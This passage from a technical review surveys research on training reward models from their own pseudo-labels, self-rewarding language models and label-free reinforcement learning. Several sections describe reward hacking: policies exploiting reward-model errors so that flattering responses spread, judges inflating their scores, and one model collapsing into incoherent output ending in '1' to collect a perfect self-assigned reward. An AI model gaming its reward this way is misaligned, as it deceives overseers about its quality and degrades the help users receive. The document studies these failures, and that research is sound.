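| Average, in percentage points | Own dataset | Other datasets |
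|---|---|---|
| Gain over teacher, plain training | 1.20 | 2.43 |
| Gain over teacher, ANCHOR | 2.27 | 3.44 |
| Shortfall from a model trained on the test dataset's own labels, plain training | 1.01 | 6.37 |
| The same shortfall, ANCHOR | −0.11 | 5.45 |

Le and colleagues describe students as fragile when the dataset changes, and the 6.37-point shortfall supports this. But 5.22 of those points remain when the student trains on its source dataset's original labels, so the teacher's labels account for only 1.15. Most of the shortfall comes from differences between the datasets, which vary in prompts, response styles and labelling rules.

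The averages don't show some large differences between individual results. A Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 54.4% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, compared with 53.0% for its teacher. The same model scored 61.0% after training on HelpSteer3's original labels and 72.6% after training on Anthropic's. ANCHOR raised the student's score to 61.2%, which suggests that plain training had damaged useful pretrained features. But with Qwen models, the ANCHOR student scored 2.6 points below its teacher on the same transfer.

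The confidence loss that helped Burns and colleagues on language tasks did not help here. Within datasets, students trained with it fell 1.56 points short of full labelling on average, compared with 1.01 for plain training. Many of these differences are small for test sets of 900 to 2,300 pairs, so the averages are more reliable than any single comparison.

### Finding a direction that pretraining has narrowed down

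Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a theory of how a teacher's labels could bring out pretrained knowledge in a reward model. Each prompt and response together form a list of d numbers, x. The true reward is a sum of terms, one per task:

reward(x) = r₁(θ₁ · x) + r₂(θ₂ · x) + … + r_K(θ_K · x).

Each θ is a direction that matters for one task, such as correctness or politeness. During pretraining, the student learned a smaller space, with s dimensions, that contains every θ, but it did not learn the individual directions. The teacher is a small network that has already learned the approximate direction for one task.

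The student generates examples that lie almost entirely in that task's smaller space, and the teacher scores them. Awano and Suzuki prove that if the teacher's errors are no larger than about 1/√s, about s^(3/2) training steps are enough to align a fixed share of the student's relevant neurons with θ. For d = 10,000 and s = 100, that is about 1,000 steps. In one version of the problem, training the teacher from human-labelled examples takes about 10 billion steps, even if it starts from the same smaller space. These counts ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

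The theorem shows that a student can learn efficiently from the teacher, but not that it becomes more accurate than the teacher. The student's guaranteed alignment error cannot fall below the teacher's error, apart from logarithmic factors. A biased teacher would violate the theorem's assumption about θ, and the student could presumably learn the wrong direction just as efficiently.

The theory also explains why early stopping might protect other abilities. If the other tasks have enough neurons of their own, the student keeps its pretrained directions for them. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples from all d dimensions can overwrite directions similar to the one the student is learning.

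### A student with exactly its teacher's capacity

The closest case to pure self-training is in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, September 2026). The teacher and student are both linear models with p weights. The teacher exactly fits n noisy human labels, and the student exactly fits the teacher's scores on m new examples. When several sets of weights fit, each model takes the one with the smallest total size. Neither model uses early stopping or a weight penalty, and the student never sees the human labels.

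If the number of pseudo-labels, m, is at least the number of weights, p, the student has enough equations to recover every weight, so it copies the teacher exactly. With fewer pseudo-labels, it keeps only the part of the teacher's weights that lies in an m-dimensional space set by the new examples. On average, this shrinks both the signal and the noise in the weights. For example, if the true weight is 1 and noise has pushed the teacher's estimate up to 3, halving the estimate to 1.5 reduces the error, but if the estimate was already 1, halving it creates an error.

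The student gains overall only if the shrinking removes more error than it creates. It shrinks weights less in directions where the data vary more. If every direction varies equally, the student cannot beat its teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi therefore assume that the variance of the i-th direction is i^(−α), and study what happens as p grows, with n and m as fixed shares of p:

- For α between 1 and 2, the student beats the teacher at every share m/p below one.
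- For α between 2 and about 2.4, it does so only when m/p is above a critical value, and still below one.

The student's gain depends on noise in the human labels and on how the data vary, much as the gain from Oymak and Gulcu's weight penalty did. Neither gain comes from new information about what people prefer.

Xu, Yao and colleagues give a related example in which a wide student improves on its teacher by training on fewer pseudo-labels than the teacher has weights. If the teacher's weights have noise variance B and there are γ pseudo-labels per weight, the gain approaches B(1 − γ). But as the number of weights grows, the noise becomes much larger than the signal. A student that always predicted zero would gain the full B, so the example shows the benefit of discarding noise more than the benefit of learning from a teacher.

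A linear reward model with 4,096 features could copy its teacher exactly from 4,096 scores. Large neural networks have far more weights than there are pseudo-labels, so developers can't use the linear threshold to choose the number of pseudo-labels. But Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study of language models in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's gain, even though the student was much larger than its teacher.

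### Preference labels from mutual consistency

A pretrained model may already have an idea of which response is better, even before any human labels it a pair. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to extract this with a method called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another:

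1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Choose another example and have the model predict its label, with the examples labelled so far in its prompt.
3. Fix contradictions. For instance, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score below. Otherwise, keep it with a probability that falls as the search continues.
5. Fine-tune the model on the final labels.

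The score is

α × (sum of log-probabilities of each label given all the others) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Without the rule against contradictions, the search on preference data almost always ended with the same label on every example. A Bradley–Terry model satisfies that rule automatically, so the rule does not help it decide which response is better. The direction comes from the prompt, which asks which response is "more helpful and harmless", and from what the model learned about those words in pretraining.

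Wen and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Alpaca, a dataset of response pairs. Training on ICM labels gave 68.0% agreement with the majority vote of four people. Training on human labels, with one annotator per pair, gave 65.5%. They also trained a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 pairs without human labels, and used it to train an assistant. The assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production human labels on average, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus did the scoring, so errors shared within the model family may have affected the result. (Anthropic reports that in an earlier version, the reward model trained without human labels also beat its human-supervised counterpart on RewardBench.)

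*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) finds that these benchmarks are easy to do well on. On Alpaca, prompting with a single randomly labelled example came within one percentage point of using correctly labelled examples. The example apparently helped mainly by showing the model what the task was.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched those in the original experiments. One other benchmark result, on common misconceptions, relied on human labels, because the contradiction check used the true labels to decide which answers had to match.

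The advantage over human labels may also disappear with more data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, accuracy with correct labels rose by around ten points. The simpler label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy. The researchers did not test ICM at this size. Their explanation is that the model learns something new from a larger set of correct labels, whereas its own labels only bring out what it already knows.

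### When the wanted preference is not the obvious one

Wen and colleagues built a test that ICM should fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun and made pairs of poems in which only the preferred one contained the word "sun". They prompted the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because neither the prompt nor what the model had learned about good poems indicated that poems about the sun were preferred.

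In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when another feature stands out more than the wanted one. They used prompting and simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, but not ICM. When they added a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points.

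Another test used political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, almost every method's answers matched the political leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. Neither training on labelled examples of an easier task nor combining many classifiers reliably fixed this.

In a mixed set of maths solutions and political opinions, the methods assigned about as much confidence to the opinions, which have no correct answer, as to the maths. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with reward models' score differences.

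### What the seed labels still have to decide

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes combining a few human labels with a pretrained model, which serves as a prior, a starting estimate of how plausible each labelling rule is. Training then favours rules that fit the human labels and to which the pretrained model gives a high probability. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best prior available in practice because it has learned from so much data. But a good model of text may still give a low probability to the preference a developer wants.

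For example, suppose the pretrained model's prior odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of "choose the longer response" over "choose the more accurate response", but people prefer accuracy, and each human label is right 75% of the time. The 1,000 seed labels in the earlier example would leave these odds unchanged, because both rules matched all of them.

On a pair where the rules disagree, a label that supports accuracy multiplies the odds of accuracy over length by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a label that supports length divides them by 3. Since three quarters of these labels support accuracy, it takes about 13 such labels on average to make the two rules equally plausible, and about 26 to make accuracy 1,000 times as plausible as length.

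Pseudo-labels can undo this if training weights them the same as human labels. In the earlier example, a seed model that judges by length adds 20,000 wrong labels on the pairs where the rules disagree, while people supplied only 26 labels for such pairs.

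## Repeated rounds while the responses being judged change

SSRM and SER label a fixed pool of responses, so the kinds of response a reward model misjudges stay as common as they were at the start. The pool changes when developers alternate between training the policy and retraining the reward model. The policy learns to write responses that score highly, and its new responses are the next to be labelled. Any kind of response the reward model overrates therefore becomes more common.

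RLHF usually maximises the average score minus β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The best policy for this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(score/β) and rescales. Suppose 1% of responses flatter the user, the reward model scores them 2 points too high, and all responses are otherwise equally good. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a flattering response by 7.4, so its share rises to 7%. If each round starts from the previous policy and the error remains, the share reaches 36% after two rounds and 80% after three, so an error that barely showed in the seed data affects most of the pool.

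### How far a policy can follow an imperfect reward model

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual result of training a policy on a fixed reward model, called *over-optimisation*. The reward model's score keeps rising, but the true reward improves only for a while and then often falls. To measure this cheaply, researchers use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labels response pairs, a smaller reward model learns from those labels, and the gold model then scores the policy trained on the smaller one.

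Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this set-up in 2023. They found that the gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and later declined, but they found no clean rule for how this depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one:

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

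Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards across responses, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The derivation treats each response's reward as an independent draw from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM could answer a given prompt. A policy can do no better than pick the best of these, and the best of N draws lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average.

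If p is 1%, for example, 3,000 comparisons limit the gain to 2.9σ, and 300,000 limit it to 4.2σ. These limits are lower than the KL limit once K exceeds 4.1 and 8.7, respectively. Optimising beyond those values of K cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

The limit holds no matter how the reward model uses the comparisons. Pseudo-labels are computed from the seed labels, so in this theory they cannot raise the limit, and M counts only the human comparisons. But the theory treats the rewards of similar responses as unrelated and leaves out the smoothness and pretrained knowledge that might make unlabelled responses useful.

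Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in M. The gold model's scores served as the "true" reward, so the experiments show how closely a policy can follow that model rather than human preferences.

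The harm from a reward model's errors depends on whether they favour the behaviour that optimisation makes more common, so true reward does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that adds the same constant to every true reward still ranks responses perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring response does no harm.

In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank over successive rounds when the reward model was retrained on new gold labels each time, though the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was the most robust option but made optimisation less flexible. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that direct preference optimisation degrades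 in a similar way when the policy moves far from its starting point.

### Self-training on shifting data

Self-training uses no new human labels. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) study how a self-trained classifier's errors change when the data shifts a little each round. Their main example uses portraits of American high-school seniors, labelled by gender. A classifier trained on photographs from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on that period but only 75% on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised accuracy on them from 75% to 77%, while self-training through the intervening years, one group of photographs at a time, raised it from 75% to 84%.

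Their theorem covers linear classifiers whose weights have a total length of at most R. The loss is 0 for an example classified correctly with a score of at least 1, rises to 1 as the score falls to zero, and stays at 1 for every wrong answer. There are four assumptions:

- In every round, some classifier of this kind has a loss of at most α*.
- Within each class, no example moves by more than ρ between rounds, and ρ is below 1/R.
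- The share of examples in each class stays the same.
- The examples are not too large on average, which matters only for finite samples.

Each round trains a new classifier on hard pseudo-labels from the previous one. With unlimited unlabelled data,

new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × old loss + α*.

The proof has two parts:

1. Moving an example by ρ changes its score by at most ρR. If the old classifier gets an example wrong after the shift, the example's score was therefore at most ρR before it, and its loss was at least 1 − ρR. The share of wrong pseudo-labels, e, is then at most the old loss divided by 1 − ρR.
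2. The best classifier for the new data has a loss of at most α* + e on the pseudo-labels, and the newly trained classifier does at least as well. Replacing the pseudo-labels with the true labels adds at most another e, so the true loss is at most α* + 2e.

Over T shifts, a starting loss of α₀ can grow to at most [2/(1 − ρR)]^(T+1) × α₀, apart from sampling error. The growth factor 2/(1 − ρR) is 2 even if the data does not move, and 4 if ρR = 0.5. With α₀ = 0.01 and a factor of 2, the smallest possible, the bound is 0.64 after five shifts. After six shifts the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, so it no longer limits the loss.

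The exponential growth is not just a weakness of the proof. For any starting loss up to 0.25 and any T, Kumar and colleagues construct a sequence of 2T shifts that meets every assumption and leaves self-training with a loss of at least

min(0.5, ½ × 2^T × α₀).

With α₀ = 0.01 and T = 5, there are ten shifts, and the loss is at least ½ × 32 × 0.01 = 0.16 even with unlimited unlabelled data. This lower bound doubles with every two further shifts, to 0.32 after twelve, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 after fourteen.

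The one-step bound covers every shift within the size limit, so it would still hold if the shift depended on the classifier's errors. But training a policy to raise a reward model's score pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates, so a shift close to the worst case is more likely than it is with photographs that change with fashion.

The limit on the size of each shift also suits policies poorly, because it applies to the furthest that any example moves. When Kumar and colleagues moved from old to new data by gradually mixing in more images from the final period, some examples in effect jumped the whole distance at once, and gradual self-training did not help. Policy training is closer to this mixing, because it makes some existing kinds of response more common and others rarer.

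### When errors add instead of multiplying

He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound in which the error grows steadily instead of exponentially. (He and Wang also led the SSRM experiments.) Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it is

final error ≤ starting error + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT),

where n is the number of unlabelled examples per round and Δ is the average distance between one round's data and the next. If each shift adds 0.01, a starting error of 0.01 grows to 0.11 after ten shifts and 0.15 after fourteen, by which time Kumar and colleagues' construction has reached 0.5.

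Errors add in this way when the classifier's output and the loss both change smoothly, because a small shift in the data can then change the loss only slightly, whatever the loss was before. Measuring the shift by its average distance also suits policy training better than using the maximum, since a shift that affects few responses counts as small. Smoothness is harder to satisfy. When one digit decides which response is better, as in the triangle problem, an accurate reward model has to change its scores abruptly, which makes the hidden constants large.

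The two results are compatible because the shifts that Kumar and colleagues allow can make TΔ too large for the additive bound to be useful. The additive bound limits the harm that retraining can do when the data moves a short distance in total, but it does not show that self-training helps. Its proof relies on each new classifier staying close to the one that labelled its data, as in the bare loop. He and colleagues' single-shift lemma, applied to the original classifier with no retraining, gives almost the same bound, the starting error plus a multiple of TΔ.

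### One model as policy and judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model as both the policy and the reward model. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of scoring responses, selected because the scores matched human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and gave each response three scores out of five. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair for direct preference optimisation.

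| | After seed training | After one round on its own labels | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Responses it scored 5 out of 5 that people ranked best | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Average response length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model improved as a judge although the later rounds trained it only to write responses. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is a form of instruction following, so a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at judging. The three-point rise in agreement was measured on 541 test examples, so some of it could be chance. Part of the higher win rate may come from GPT-4, the judge, favoring longer responses, since the responses more than doubled in length. In a small blind test, the researchers also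 preferred the later models' responses.

Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is the seed training, so the model learned from its own labels only twice. They leave open whether the policy would eventually exploit its own judgements.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) continued for four rounds with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after similar training on human-ranked responses. The model also compared pairs of its own judgements, and the first two rounds trained it to produce judgements more like the winning ones. To stop responses from growing longer, the method chose the shortest of the top-scoring responses as the winner of each pair. The model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%.

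The judge's agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement did not last through the later rounds. The paper attributes this to a growing difference between the model's responses and the human-written ones in the test. Training the judge also introduced new biases. When the model compared two of its judgements, it preferred the one with the higher score in 63% of cases at first and 98% after one round. The average score it gave a fixed set of responses rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds, which leaves little room to distinguish good responses from better ones. The policy's win rate kept rising, so a developer who tracked only that would have missed these changes in the judge.

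### A theory in which the model rewards its own favourites

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give guarantees for repeated self-rewarding. The reward in their theory is not a score out of five. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives to a response:

reward(response) = log π(response | prompt).

With perfect training, each round raises every response's probability to some fixed power above one and then rescales. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the power is 2:

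| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 50% | 66% | 87% |
| Response B | 30% | 24% | 11% |
| Response C | 20% | 11% | 2% |

The order never changes, so if people prefer B, training makes the model less likely to write it. This counts as success in the theory, which defines failure as the share of prompts for which the model gives its own most likely response too low a probability. Human preference is not part of the reward, the assumptions or the conclusion. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

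A single round can fail badly even by this measure. Let κ₀ be the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for its favourite response. If that probability is always 10%, then κ₀ = 10. In the hardest cases, any method that uses n samples for one round leaves the favourite with a probability of at most one half on at least about

√(κ₀ × log(number of candidate models) / n)

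of the prompts. For long responses κ₀ can be huge. If the most likely next word has a probability of at most 90% at each of 100 steps, κ₀ is at least 38,000.

For T rounds, and again leaving out logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the favourite's probability is at most 1 − δ is at most about

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap between the log-probabilities of the favourite and its nearest competitor. The theorem also assumes that the ideal model is among the candidates. The second term in the brackets, which contains the starting model's κ₀, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.1, each round divides it by 5.7. Fu and colleagues conclude from this that repeated rounds overcome a poor start.

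The definition of c weakens that conclusion. The minimum includes the starting model, so c is at most 1/κ₀ and the permanent term 1/√c is at least √κ₀. The bound therefore never falls below a level set by the starting model's lack of confidence. Even if it did, the theorem would show only that a model becomes confident in the responses it favoured at the start. Rewards that measure only a model's agreement with itself have also led to collapse in practice.

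### Mutual-Taught: assuming that newer responses are better

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, keep the policy and the reward model separate and take labels from the order in which the responses were written. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Train the policy on its own responses, ranked by the current reward model.
2. Keep the version of the policy that most often beats the previous policy, according to the same reward model. Stop if it wins less than 60% of the time.
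3. Have the old and new policies answer the same prompts, and label the new policy's response as the better one.
4. Drop the pairs on which the reward model strongly prefers the old response, and retrain the reward model on the rest, along with some pairs it labelled itself.

This differs from ordinary self-training only on pairs where the reward model slightly prefers the old response. On those pairs, the label contradicts the model's choice and could correct an error, while on all other pairs the label repeats the model's choice.

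The table gives the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench:

| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| After one cycle | 98.3 | 63.9 | 85.1 | 95.8 | 85.8 |
| After two cycles | 98.2 | 66.3 | 87.8 | 95.7 | 87.0 |

Reasoning accounts for the whole net gain, since the small changes in the other categories cancel out. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the policy starting out stronger in reasoning, which gave the reward model better training pairs in that category. The policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as judge, rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. Repeated training against a fixed reward model reached 47.2%. The improved reward model also helped a different policy, Mistral-7B, which reached 46.8% with the improved model and 42.0% with the original.

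The time-based labels may not explain why the reward model became more accurate. When Shi and colleagues labelled the same pairs with the reward model's own choices instead, accuracy on RewardBench was slightly higher, but the resulting policy did worse.

The method depends on newer responses being better than older ones, which is probably true of most of them before over-optimisation sets in. Once the true reward starts to fall, most of the labels could be wrong, and each wrong label would train the reward model to favour whatever the policy had learned to exploit. The selection in step 2 cannot detect these errors because it uses the reward model's scores. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that over-optimisation may occur if the cycles continue without limit.

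Their convergence theorem rules out the problem by assumption, since it requires exact optimisation and pseudo-labels that match the true best distribution of responses on average. It shows that the average score the current reward model gives to ideal responses does not decrease. A reward model could raise this average by adding a point to every score, without changing how it ranks any pair of responses.

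### SAVE: labels from the reward model's expected score

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, a method that updates the reward model continuously while the policy trains. SAVE gives the reward model a second output that predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses. SAVE labels those that score above the prediction as good and those below it as bad, then trains the reward model to push the two groups further apart.

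At first, SAVE drops responses that score within 1.1 points of the prediction. This threshold falls to zero halfway through training, after which every response passes. SAVE also skips prompts whose responses all score above the prediction or all score below it. In one case, the policy answered a question with both "color cinematography" and "color motion-picture photography", which are equally correct. They scored 7.5 and 7.7, well above the prediction of 5.4, so SAVE labelled both as good. A method that pairs the highest score with the lowest would have trained the reward model to prefer one of them.

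The results below are percentages. The average covers six benchmarks, and PPE Preference, one of the six, uses human votes from Chatbot Arena.

| Reward model | Average | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 76.0 | 68.4 |
| After more training on existing preference data | 76.4 | 68.5 |
| SAVE with a weaker policy (Qwen2.5-3B) | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| SAVE with a stronger policy (Qwen3-4B) | 77.3 | 68.6 |
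| SAVE with the stronger policy held fixed | 76.5 | 67.8 |
| Actual group average instead of the prediction, stronger policy | 68.6 | 60.0 |

The gain was largest when the policy kept changing, which suggests that new responses helped. But agreement with human votes barely changed with the stronger policy and fell by 0.9 points with the weaker one, so the benchmark closest to the majority preference gives little evidence of improvement. Policies trained with the updated reward model won more often on AlpacaEval 2 (54.2% compared with 51.7%), but a language model judged the responses. Wang and colleagues note that human preference studies would provide stronger evidence.

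Replacing the predicted average with the actual one lowered performance by more than seven points. One possible reason is that some responses always fall below the actual average, so the reward model has to separate responses even when all are equally good. This can't be the whole explanation, because pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses also forces a separation, yet it left average performance almost unchanged at 76.1%. The drop still shows that a small change in labelling can do a lot of damage when the loop includes no human labels.

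For any given prompt, a response that SAVE labels good always scores higher than one it labels bad, so the labels agree with the reward model's existing ranking. The theory therefore has to explain how these labels could expose the reward model's errors. It assumes that policy training increases the reward model's true error on the policy's responses, that the reward model's training loss rises with that error, and that the KL penalty does not cancel the effect. If so, training the policy also produces harder examples for the reward model.

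The argument depends on the link between true error and training loss, which is doubtful for the errors that matter most. If the reward model confidently overrates flattery, flattering responses score far above the prediction, SAVE labels them as good, and the loss on them can be low. The theory also does not show that training on the harder examples corrects their labels.

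## Recorded cases of self-training collapse

The best-documented failures of self-training come from mathematics, where researchers can check a model's answers against known correct ones at every stage. In many of these experiments, a policy learns from its own judgments with no separate reward model, but the loop has the same form as when a reward model learns from its own labels. The experiments usually relabel at every training step, so one run can contain over a thousand rounds of relabelling, compared with a few in SSRM and SER.

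A *collapse* is a fall in overall accuracy, which anyone with a test set can see. Collapses have occurred in self-training, and so has drift confined to one kind of example, which can continue while overall accuracy rises.

### A model rewarded for agreeing with itself

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model write 32 responses to each problem and used the most common final answer as the pseudo-label. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding every response that reached that answer. Each training step used 16 problems.

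They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, and tested it on three other sets of contest problems. Its accuracy roughly doubled, at first rising as fast as that of a model trained with the correct answers. It peaked between steps 400 and 600, at about 75% of the level that model eventually reached. Each step used 16 problems, so the peak came after fewer than 10,000 problems, before the model had finished its first pass through the data.

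Accuracy then fell sharply, just as the model's self-assigned reward and its KL divergence from the original model jumped. By step 1,200, the model responded to every problem with a few incoherent words and then the answer "1".

That behaviour gets a perfect reward because all 32 answers are identical and so match the majority. Wei and colleagues' objective guards against such solutions by also penalising disagreement with the seed model's fixed labels. Majority-vote training has no fixed labels to provide this check, because its labels change as the model changes.

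Shafayat and colleagues tested this by taking majority answers from the original model once and training on those fixed labels. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as the peak with changing labels. This is good evidence that the unmet condition was stable data, although the labels had changed, not the problems. They did not measure expansion.

A Bradley–Terry reward model can't rank the first response higher in every pair, but it could still learn to always score the longer response higher. That rule is just as consistent as always ranking the first response higher, and much harder to detect.

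### Other self-generated rewards

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared majority voting with four rewards based on a model's confidence in its own words. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller model, on the DAPO problems. Every reward produced an early gain and a later fall, but the failures looked different:

- **Majority voting and self-certainty**, which rewards next-word predictions that are far from uniform, declined most slowly.
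- **The probability of the whole response** made responses very short. Each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one. If every word has a probability of 90%, ten words have a joint probability of 35% and twenty have 12%.
- **Two rewards based on entropy**, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next word, made responses repetitive. The rewards average over the words of a response, so repeating a predictable phrase raises them.

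Tuning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. With the most stable settings He, Zuo and colleagues found, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps.

They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time. In 22 cases, it only became more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a proposition that predicts this pattern: rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most frequent answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

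Taking more votes makes the majority label more reliable only if the model's most likely answer is correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes wrong labels caused by the model's bias toward a wrong answer from those caused by chance in a finite sample. If a problem has two plausible answers and the model gives the correct one 45% of the time, five votes produce the correct label 41% of the time, but 65 votes do so only 21% of the time, because a larger sample is less likely to overcome the bias by chance.

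### Why small training sets did not collapse

Whether training collapsed depended more on the size of the training set than on the quality of the labels. He, Zuo and colleagues trained on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable on subsets of 32 and 128 problems but collapsed on those of 512 or more. They repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, and the model collapsed in every run with 512 problems and in none with 32.

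They then chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was mostly wrong. After 100 steps every pseudo-label was wrong, yet accuracy on two sets of contest problems still improved. Wrong labels alone are therefore not enough to cause a collapse. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority-vote rewards can often replace verified ones, but states that it is unsettled when label-free training works.

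Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effect of size. Each problem in the theory has two possible answers, + and −. The model answers + to problem i with probability p = σ(zᵢ), where

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

The number uᵢ belongs to that problem alone. All the problems share v, which might represent a general liking for one answer, and λ sets how strongly v affects each of them. With three sampled answers per problem, majority-vote training pushes zᵢ by an average of

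F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

which always points towards the answer the model already prefers.

If half of the problems lean each way, their pushes on v cancel. If chance then raises v slightly, problems that lean towards + push a little harder and those that lean towards − push a little less, so v rises further. This feedback lasts only while p is between about 21% and 79%. Once the answer to a problem has settled, that problem counteracts the shared push.

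A larger training set gives the feedback more time. With N problems, each receives only 1/N of the training, so it settles more slowly, whereas v collects pushes from all of them. In Ding's simulations, every problem ended up with the same answer once

λ² × N × ln(0.096/F₀)

exceeded about 2.6. Here F₀ is the size of the push at the start, and 0.096 is its largest possible value. For λ = 0.1, an illustrative choice, a model that starts with 62% confidence in its preferred answers collapses above roughly 500 problems. One that starts with 73% confidence can take about 4,500.

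In a small Transformer network, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back, which shows that the direction caused the collapse in that network. The theory also fits the pattern in the large models that He, Zuo and colleagues trained, but that fit does not establish the cause. Ding's forecasts from the state of a network before training were right no more often than predicting collapse every time.

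A reward model's weight on length is presumably a shared parameter of this kind, because it affects the scores of every pair. The pools in preference self-training are also far larger than 512 examples. However, SSRM kept its seed labels in the training set and changed its pseudo-labels only between rounds, which may be why it showed no general collapse.

### Losses behind a rising average

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) follows individual problems through majority-vote training. The researchers trained three models on the unlabelled problems of a benchmark, with 64 answers per problem, and compared how often each problem received a correct answer before and after training. The table gives the results for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. "Learned" problems are those the model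 failed before training and solved afterward.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Problems that got worse | Problems learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.9% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2% | 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% | 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Llama's average rose by eight points although its accuracy fell on 53.8% of the problems. The gains came mostly from problems on which the correct answer already tended to win the vote. This is drift without collapse, like the fall in PairRM's Chat Hard score, but on a larger scale. The model may have solved some of the problems that got worse only occasionally at the start, so the declines do not mean that it lost the ability to solve half the benchmark.

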